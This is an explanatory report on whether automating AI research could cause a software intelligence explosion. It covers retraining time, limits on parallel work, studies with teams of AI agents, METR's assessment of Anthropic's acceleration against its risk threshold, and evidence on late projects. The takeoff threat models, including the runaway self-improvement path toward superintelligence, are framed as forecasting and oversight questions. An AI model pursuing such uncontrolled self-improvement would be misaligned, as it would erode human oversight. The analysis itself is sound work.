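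A simple version of that calculation also shows why faster research should shorten training runs. Suppose a run must use the chips and algorithms available when it starts, and that together these improve at a continuous rate g per year. If the run lasts T years and must finish by a fixed date, the amount of training it achieves is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. On those figures, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch's own estimate. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the best length would fall to about six weeks.

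Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which algorithms do improve at about that pace once AI has taken over the research. The company uses half of its training compute to find better algorithms and half to keep retraining its AI. Progress starts slowly because the new training at first adds little to the total from a long first run. After 60 days, each unit of new training is worth four of the old, but the total has grown only 1.6-fold. The table gives the time until capabilities become infinite in the model, though in reality they would reach some other limit first.

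| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, if the first run took 100 days | If the first run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

With a 100-day first run, retraining makes the process take at least three times as long. Part of the delay occurs because retraining uses compute that would otherwise go to research. The effect is also much larger than 20% because the spreadsheet starts with software progress already about ten times as fast as in 2025 but training runs no shorter. The 20% estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their runs as progress speeds up. A company that chose the best length for its runs would be closer to the 30-day column if it saw the acceleration coming.

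Some improvements don't need retraining, such as better prompts, better use of tools and more efficient ways to run the same model. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude that workarounds could still allow a runaway feedback loop. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast depends on workarounds of some kind, because its last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence, takes about eight weeks, which is shorter than a single 100-day training run.

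The AI Futures Model left out the time needed for retraining until August 2026, when the AI Futures Project updated it to simulate the leading AI's training run, so that better algorithms take effect only through training. With this change, simulated takeoffs became somewhat slower, and very fast ones became less likely.

### A minimum length for each cycle

Davidson's spreadsheet can reach infinity because its cycles of improvement can keep getting shorter indefinitely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines what happens if something stops them from getting shorter. Ord calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the "generation time".

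Suppose the first cycle takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many cycles then fit into four years, because 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4. Capability can become infinite by then even if each cycle adds only a fixed amount. But if every cycle must take at least, say, a week, only a finite number fit into four years, and capability stays finite however much each cycle adds.

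Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each loop of improvement must take. An AI can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but better training methods take months, and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so their gains would probably run out quickly unless the slower parts improved too.

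Progress can still be very fast when cycles have a minimum length. If each cycle improves capability by the same proportion, growth accelerates while the cycles get shorter, then settles at a steady exponential rate once they reach the minimum. With one doubling per cycle, a minimum of 100 days would allow roughly a 13-fold improvement per year, and a minimum of one month would allow 4,096-fold. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on how short the cycle can get. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their current generation times.

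### Trammell's limit on parallel work

Research also takes time because people have to divide it up, learn from one another's results and put the pieces together. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers run many of the tests at once.

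Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In this model, research effort counts only up to the amount that the technology can put to use at once. If L is research effort and P is that maximum, effective research is

R = min(L, P)

The consequences are easiest to see by putting R into a standard growth equation, which Ord also discusses:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the quality of AI software, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software provides proportionally more AI labour, so L grows in proportion to A. If P grows as A^k, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β) while research effort is scarcer than parallelization technology, and to A^(kλ−β) once parallelization technology is scarcer.

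The table uses λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, which give Davidson's central estimate of five doublings when parallel work has no limit. The three cases come from Trammell, but k and the numbers are illustrative.

| Growth of parallelization technology | Condition | Example | Software doublings needed to double the pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | k ≥ 1 | k = 1 | 5 | Explosion unchanged |
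| Slower than research effort, but more than enough to offset harder ideas | β/λ < k < 1 | k = 0.8 | 10 | Slower explosion |
| Only enough to offset harder ideas | k = β/λ | k = 0.6 | The pace never doubles | Steady exponential growth |

A fairly small shortfall is enough to prevent the explosion. In the last row, each doubling of software quality still lets 52% more researchers work together productively, but the explosion needs more than that. Automation could still make progress much faster than it was with human researchers without making it accelerate indefinitely.

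Forecasters usually argue for an explosion by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up with research inputs. The historical data therefore give little information about k, which matters only when the number of researchers grows very quickly.

Trammell also gives several reasons why the limit may not matter much. One is that AI copies can share what they know so easily that replacing human researchers with them could greatly raise P in a single jump. If k is 0.6 and P starts at ten times the available research effort after that jump, software can improve about 300-fold before the limit takes effect. If P starts at a thousand times that effort, software can improve about 30-million-fold. Trammell presents the limit mainly as a long-run constraint, and on these numbers it might not affect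 the first year of a takeoff.

Making AI researchers more capable raises the ceiling on research capacity, which adding more copies can't do. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an AI that can do only some research tasks faces the same kind of ceiling as in the uplift formula, however much compute it has. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, an AI that can do 90% of them can raise research capacity at most 100-fold, and one that can do 95% can raise it at most 400-fold.

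Diversity could eventually be another counterweight, but for now Trammell considers it a severe limitation that copies of one AI share the same biases. Trammell suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins. *If You Had One Shot* (Arora, Hasan and Miles, 2025) models a similar problem, in which experimenters who all move towards the most promising approach may become less likely to find a solution. But artificial neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, so Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually be more diverse than human ones.

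### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Trammell proposes measuring the limit directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The experiment would have to separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Repeating it with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the number of agents that can work together. Researchers could also study past improvements to NanoGPT and ask which of them people could have found at the same time.

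Some experiments have come close to this design. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) gave teams of agents six hours to rebuild each of five large programs from scratch. A single agent's work passed 19.3% of the tests on average, while teams of 8, 32 and 128 agents reached 20.7%, 26.5% and 28.8%. On one program, the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

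The time a team takes to reach a given score is more relevant to forecasts. On pandoc, a team of 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check. A team of 32 took an hour, a team of 8 took an hour and a half, and a single agent hadn't reached 30% after two hours. The team of 128 was about three times as fast as the team of 8, with sixteen times as many agents, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. This estimate is rough because it rests on one program and half-hourly checks. Rebuilding an existing program, with tests to show what works, is also probably easier to divide up than research.

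Results on more open-ended problems are less consistent. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working separately did better than one on three of four tasks, and on one of these their best score was 21% higher. They gained nothing on the other task, research on the small language model nanochat, which was the closest of the four to Trammell's proposal. Even where extra agents helped, progress usually slowed as their sessions grew longer. Letting them communicate didn't prevent this, but making them forget their earlier sessions helped. On the one task where separate agents kept improving, a communicating team that also forgot still finished 15% ahead.

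How agents divide the work matters too. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested teams that wrote low-level programs for graphics chips. When agents shared their experience and had specialised roles, their programs ran with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than those of agents working independently. Sharing worked less well without specialised roles in all seven comparisons. Indiscriminate sharing can lead all the agents to settle on the same idea too early. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) also describes a "coordination tax", which arises because agents have to compress what they know into messages to one another. On tasks that require long interaction with an environment, this overhead and the spread of errors can outweigh the benefit of a larger team.

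Some apparent limits are easy to remove. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system with more than a thousand agent sessions. Early on, agents had reserved all the graphics chips and others were queuing, yet the chips were busy only about 13% of the time. Each reservation also covered preparatory work that didn't need a graphics chip. After the developers moved some of that work out of the reservation and made several other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many candidate programs per hour on the same chips. Adding agents before these changes would probably just have lengthened the queue. *AutoScientists* (2026) recommends using no more experiment agents than the available compute can keep busy.

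Extra agents help more when each has its own equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), every added agent had its own robot to test its ideas on, and larger teams took much less time to find a reliable way to control the robots.

*AIRA_2* (2026) fits the performance of research agents with a formula in which a team's score depends on the product of the logarithms of the number of agents and the time they have. Once a team is large, each further equal increase in that product requires about ten times as many agents. Under the formula, enough agents could still approach a perfect score in any amount of time, however short. But the researchers chose the formula partly for that property, so the fit is no evidence against the kind of ceiling Trammell describes.

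## What measured speedups show about bottlenecks

Experiments with teams of AI agents leave out the people who still direct most AI research. Other studies measure how AI affects people's work in their ordinary jobs, at scales from a single programming task to a whole AI company. If slow steps limit the overall speedup, large gains on individual tasks should shrink at each larger scale.

### METR's trials with developers

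In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on mature codebases, randomly allowing or forbidding AI use on each task. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them by about 19%. Kwa's figures for wordier code come from developers in this trial, so even on single tasks, more code didn't mean faster work.

In a follow-up with newer tools, METR estimated that developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains why the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and might have had to do it by hand in the trial. Many developers also now run several agents at once. If someone starts four tasks together and finishes them all in an hour, the recorded time is an hour for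 each task, although the average is fifteen minutes.

METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable. It may also become more expensive as AI improves, because someone still has to do the comparison tasks without AI.

### Surveys of speed and value

Survey estimates of AI speedup depend heavily on the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that their tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times.

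As with the Mythos Preview survey, the answers can differ because people take on tasks that are worth doing only with AI. Suppose AI cuts a ten-hour job to one hour, but the result is worth only two hours of the researcher's time. The gain is tenfold in speed but only twofold in value. Some of the speedup therefore doesn't become added value even within one person's job, before the work has to wait for review or computing hardware.

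Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, gave lower answers than any other group. METR could examine public work by two of the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. Respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the trial that measured a slowdown, although that trial involved different people and tasks.

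In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a small staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR concluded in its review that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its surveys for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, so each answer made up more than 5% of the total.

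METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. But it criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Anthropic's later poll about Mythos Preview had 130 respondents and produced an estimate of a fourfold gain, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they prioritise surveying managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work.

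### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output meant the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026, using 196,212 pull requests and logs of who used AI tools and when.

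The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, a 2.09-fold increase. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used developers whose AI use hadn't changed to account for the general trend. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its old level as they used it more. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, so He and colleagues couldn't tell how much of it came from AI. They estimated that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09 in total.

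The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by only about 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. The slowdown in METR's first trial also occurred on mature code.

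Review didn't speed up nearly as much as writing. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company relied increasingly on AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

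The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21/39), only slightly more than the number of reviewers. By a rough calculation, if the old standard had held, with 39% of pull requests needing such a comment, and reviewers had commented on no more than they actually did, the company's output could have risen only 1.7-fold, and output per developer would have risen by about 13% instead of 109%.

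The company therefore avoided a severe bottleneck by changing the process, which Amdahl's formula doesn't allow for. The effect on code quality is less clear. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of the merged changes, but He and colleagues point out that such measures miss defects that take longer to appear. They also found that some delay remained. After adjusting for author, month and size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes to get from first human review to merging.

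The company's monthly spending on Claude Code, a coding tool, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and its spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The computing power this pays for matters more at an AI company, which also needs it for experiments.

He and colleagues didn't measure what the additional code achieved. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) came closer by also tracking software releases and downloads. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

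If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, Amdahl's law implies that coding took about 36% of the work on a release. But developers might also have put more into each release, or written code that added little to the product. The 180% increase in coding speed is the top of a range, so the usual gap between coding and releases may be smaller.

### The work that Claude leads at Anthropic

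Gains on well-defined tasks at AI companies can be far larger. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These figures measure the speedup of the code, not of the research, and they depend on how inefficient the original code was.

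A test of open-ended research gave a similar result, with a clearer limit. Anthropic asked Claude agents to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. It scored the methods by how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

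Anthropic expects the remaining human work to limit AI development if people can't keep up with what Claude produces. Code review has already become a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Choosing among them requires judgment, and Claude's is still inconsistent. In 129 moments Anthropic examined where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time. In another 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, Claude models suggested something better only about 20% of the time.

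Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90%.

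IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and grouped them into 378 categories. Claude examined how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. The estimate therefore depends on Claude's judgment of its own contribution.

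The 26% is the share of work Claude leads, and it is consistent with a wide range of speedups. If that work took no time and everything else stayed the same, Amdahl's law would give an overall speedup of 1.35. If the work on which Claude collaborates also went twice as fast, leaving 10% unchanged, the speedup would be about 2.4. If all the work Claude leads or collaborates on took no time, the speedup would be 10. Most of the difference comes from the collaborative work, and the index doesn't measure how much faster that has become.

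### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR looked at how fast the company's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

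METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, that index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

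METR also tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, the same figure that Lifland and colleagues estimated. AI was already giving some help before October 2025, so a comparison with no AI would give a slightly higher figure.

Computing power grew over the same period, but growth at the usual rate can't explain why progress sped up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it either. The remaining possible causes include more staff, more compute for experiments and a better training method.

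The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), argues that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar amount in late 2025, and each company has had only one such speedup.

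METR's results partly fit this explanation. METR thinks causes other than AI help probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. But a single change in training should produce one jump to a new steady rate, whereas help from AI should keep increasing as the models improve. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. That slightly favours continued acceleration, but the increase is small compared with the uncertainty.

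Outsiders can't check METR's reasons for blaming AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not be decisive.

Anthropic's public statements are also hard to treat as measurements. In an August document, the company said that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the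 models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at a doubling of the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. The company can meet it by observing or expecting such a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended stock market filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models. Because the announcement is partly a forecast, it isn't independent evidence that the forecasts are right.

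### What the gap between code and progress can reveal

Anthropic's code output per engineer has risen about 45-fold, while AI has made the company's AI progress perhaps 1.7 times as fast. A model with no hard limit also predicts a large gap between these two figures, so the gap doesn't prove that such a limit exists. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the elasticity is 1, the uplift formula and Greenblatt's formula together convert a 45-fold rise in code into overall AI progress 2.2 times as fast. The difference between 2.2 and 1.7 is well within the uncertainty of both figures.

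The 1.7 figure is equally compatible with a hard limit. If labour and experiment compute have an elasticity of 0.5, overall progress can never be more than about 1.8 times as fast, so Anthropic would already be close to the maximum. The next table shows what each version of Greenblatt's formula requires to explain the current rate, and what it predicts if staff speed doubles again.

| Relationship between labour and experiment compute | Labour acceleration needed for progress to go 1.7 times as fast | Speed of progress if that labour acceleration doubles | Upper limit |
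|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, exponent on labour 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.55 | none |
| No ceiling, exponent on labour 0.55 | 3.7 | 2.33 | none |
| No ceiling, exponent on labour 0.3 | 11 | 2.02 | none |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 15 | 1.76 | 1.81 |

An accurate measure of labour acceleration would help tell these cases apart, but the only available figures are staff estimates. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff informally put their uplift from internal models at about 12 times. Taken literally, that would suggest compute is a severe constraint. But respondents to METR's survey reported speed gains well above their gains in value. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate to a similar extent or more, their answers could also fit the weaker constraints.

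Cotra explains the 12 differently. If compute and labour matter about equally, doubling the overall pace of progress requires staff to work roughly 4 to 9 times as fast. But faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so after several months the company might need about a tenfold speedup just to maintain the new pace. On that account, labour has to keep speeding up, but the high figure doesn't require a ceiling on what labour can achieve.

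The speed of progress so far is some evidence against the strictest limits. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, which is below METR's central estimate. But the benchmarks behind METR's estimate mostly contain tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest for AI to practise on. Models could improve more slowly at open-ended research, where the remaining bottlenecks most likely are.

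METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If METR is right, the last row of the table, which assumes an elasticity of 0.5, is probably wrong, because progress would already have almost stopped accelerating. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outside readers can't tell whether METR looked at compute, human review and the choice of experiments separately, or how close each one is to becoming a limit.

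## Hofstadter's law and the evidence on late projects

A takeoff forecast depends on how long the research would take humans alone, as well as on how much AI speeds it up. People often underestimate how long large projects will take, so a forecast could be wrong even with an exact measure of the speedup.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter stated the law in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. "It always takes longer than you expect," he wrote, "even when you take into account Hofstadter's Law." His example was computer chess. Early on, people expected a computer to become world champion in about ten years, but ten years later that still seemed more than ten years away.

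Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the university course page *Philosophy of Computer Science*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after their forecast and 18 years after Hofstadter's book. Doubling their estimate to twenty years would still have given a date 19 years too early. Doubling it again would have given 1998, only a year late, but nobody in 1958 could have known that two doublings would be about right.

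### Why the law gives no usable number

Suppose every project takes 1.3 times as long as its planner expects. A planner who knows this raises a 10-month estimate to 13 months. But the law applies to the new estimate too, so the planner must raise it to 16.9 months, then to 22, and after ten corrections to about 138. Taken literally, the law means that no finite estimate is long enough, yet real projects do finish. The law is a joke about a bias that persists even when people know about it, and it can't work as a formula.

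Under a weaker version of the law, where the first estimate is 30% short, the second 15%, the third 7.5% and so on, the estimates do settle, at about 17 months. The useful quantity is therefore how late projects run after their planners have allowed for delay, which researchers can measure.

### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a testable version of the idea, also in 1979. They used the term "planning fallacy" for people's confidence that their own project will go to plan, even when they know that most similar projects ran late. They explained that people usually take the inside view of their own work, which means they imagine completing each step of the project, and they rarely imagine the things that will go wrong. Someone who takes the outside view instead looks at how long similar projects took.

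Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses when they would hand them in. The students also gave one date assuming everything went as well as possible and another assuming everything went as badly as possible.

| Prediction | Average number of days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 11% |
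| Best guess | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | – |

The worst-case prediction is the closest thing here to a test of Hofstadter's law, because the students were allowing for trouble. On average they still finished a week later than their worst-case prediction, though the difference was not statistically significant. The averages also leave out four students who hadn't finished two semesters later. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes a study in which programming students also allowed too little for the unexpected. They gave ranges that should have contained the actual time in 98% of cases, but only 57% did.

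In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the work, 7% about past experience and 3% about possible problems. When students explained why earlier work had been late, they tended to blame temporary causes specific to that work, so they had little reason to expect the same delay again.

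Some of this lateness comes from people misjudging when they will get round to the work, rather than how much work there is. In a further experiment, students expected to finish a computer exercise in 5.5 days on average but took 6.8, although the exercise itself took only about an hour. Those with a later deadline finished later. The student experiments are therefore better evidence about when people get round to a task than about how much work a project needs.

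The same experiment tested the outside view as a remedy. Reminding students how close to the deadline they usually finished made no significant difference. The bias disappeared only when they also had to describe how they might finish this exercise at their usual time. Those students predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. But individual predictions were no more accurate, missing by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 without the remedy.

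### How late software projects run

The "always" in Hofstadter's law is wrong. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed research on time predictions and found no general tendency to underestimate how long work will take. In software development, people predicted the time for small tasks without bias or overestimated it. Projects of at least 100 working hours had a median overrun of about 20%. Larger projects have more steps to forget and more chances of a serious problem.

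Surveys of whole projects give somewhat higher figures. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, concluded that 60–80% of projects exceed their budget or schedule, and that the average overrun in cost or effort is probably 30–40%. Only one of the surveys they reviewed reported the size of schedule overruns, which was 22%, compared with 34% for costs. None of the surveys used a random sample, and most relied on questionnaires that managers filled in about their own projects. Jørgensen's InfoQ article, *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, gives an average overrun of about 30% and reports little improvement since the 1980s.

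The consultancy Standish Group reported a much larger average cost overrun, 89%, in its 1994 *Chaos Report*. Moløkken and Jørgensen distrust this figure because the company refused to explain how it chose its sample, and because its questionnaire seems to have had no way to record a project that finished ahead of plan. *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, by Jørgensen and Moløkken, gives the report's figure as 189%. This is probably the same result, since a project that costs 189% of its budget is 89% over.

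The largest dataset shows a different pattern from the surveys. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, and overruns were about as common as underruns. But on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, because a few had extreme overruns. The worst was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

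Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that large overruns follow a power law, in which the number of projects falls by a constant factor each time the overrun ratio doubles. In their fitted curve for costs, about 41 of every 100 projects that exceed some large multiple of their budget also exceed twice that multiple. Extreme delays are rarer. In the curve for schedules, which they fitted to 962 projects, the corresponding figure is only about 20 of every 100.

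They suggest that the extreme cases occur because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. They simulated a system of 300 components in which a random component overran and the problem spread to every component that depended on it. The resulting totals also followed a power law. The simulation assumed that each affected component overran as badly as the first, so it is evidence that the mechanism could produce such a pattern, but not that it did so in real projects.

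### Why the average is worse than the typical case

A project can finish early by no more than its planned length, but it can finish late by any amount. Suppose three projects are each planned to take 10 months, and they take 5, 10 and 20 months. The median matches the plan, but the average is 11.7 months.

The lognormal distribution extends this example to any number of projects. The logarithm of the ratio between actual and planned time follows a bell curve, so a project is as likely to take at least twice the median as to take half of it or less. If s is the standard deviation of that logarithm, then

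average ratio = median ratio × e^(s²/2)

The next table assumes a median ratio of 1.2, as in the larger software projects, and changes only the spread.

| Spread s | Median ratio | Average ratio | One project in ten exceeds | One in a hundred exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.36 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.98 | 4.3 | 12.3 |

The typical overrun is 20% in every row, but with the widest spread the average project takes almost twice as long as planned. In one study that Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite, 106 software projects at one company took twice as long as estimated on average, and the ratios of actual to estimated time fitted a lognormal distribution. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law fitted their own cost data better than a lognormal, so very large overruns may be more common than this table implies.

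The difference matters most when a planner adds up many steps. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of a drive to work that most often takes 30 minutes but takes 40 on average, so 200 trips will take about 8,000 minutes, not 6,000. They also describe an IT project with 443 tasks, of which planners overestimated 215 and underestimated 196. The project still took 15% more hours than the sum of the estimates, because an overrun can be several times a task's estimate, while the time saved can't exceed the estimate.

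### Reference class forecasting

The standard remedy is to apply the outside view with numbers. Reference class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg has promoted for large public projects, works as follows:

1. Estimate the project in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a group of similar finished projects, including those that went badly.
3. For each of them, divide the actual time by the time its planners estimated at the same stage.
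4. Put the ratios in order.
5. Multiply the new estimate by the ratio that gives the level of confidence required.

Suppose the estimate is 20 months and ten earlier projects had ratios of actual to estimated duration of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.8. The median is 1.2, so the project has an even chance of finishing within 24 months. Eight of the ten had a ratio of 1.6 or less, so a planner who wants to be 80% sure should allow 32 months. The average ratio is 1.5, so a planner adding up the time for many such projects should use 30 months for each.

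This method avoids Hofstadter's endless corrections. Earlier planners also knew that projects run late, and the ratios measure how late their projects ran even after they had allowed for delay. One correction is therefore enough if the new planner has made a similar allowance. A planner who has already added time based on past overruns would count the delay twice by also applying the correction.

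The essay *Planning Fallacy* advises asking how long similar projects took and ignoring everything special about the new one, even if the answer sounds "hideously long". According to InfoQ, using data from similar projects makes software estimates more accurate. But Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen knew of no research on how accurate people become when they adjust a first guess for their usual error.

Choosing the group is the hardest step, because a planner can always find a reason why some earlier project was different. Multiplying a 20-month plan by the median cost ratio from Flyvbjerg and colleagues leaves it at 20 months, but using the median for larger software projects raises it to 24. The records are also incomplete. Only 29 of the 367 firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked for data agreed to provide it, and the dataset leaves out cancelled projects, which had probably gone worse than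 most. A small group may also contain no disasters, even if one project in fifty becomes one. For a project unlike any before it, there may be no suitable group.

### Selection, low bids and padding

Projects can overrun on average even if estimators are unbiased. Suppose three firms bid for a job that will take 100 days, estimating 80, 100 and 120. Their average is right, but a client who chooses the lowest bid gets a project that runs 25% over. Economists call this the winner's curse. *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects* (Jørgensen, 2013) tested the idea with a statistical model and with software professionals who estimated tasks and then completed them. Selecting low estimates could explain much of the overrun. Evidence from real projects was consistent with this, but had other possible explanations.

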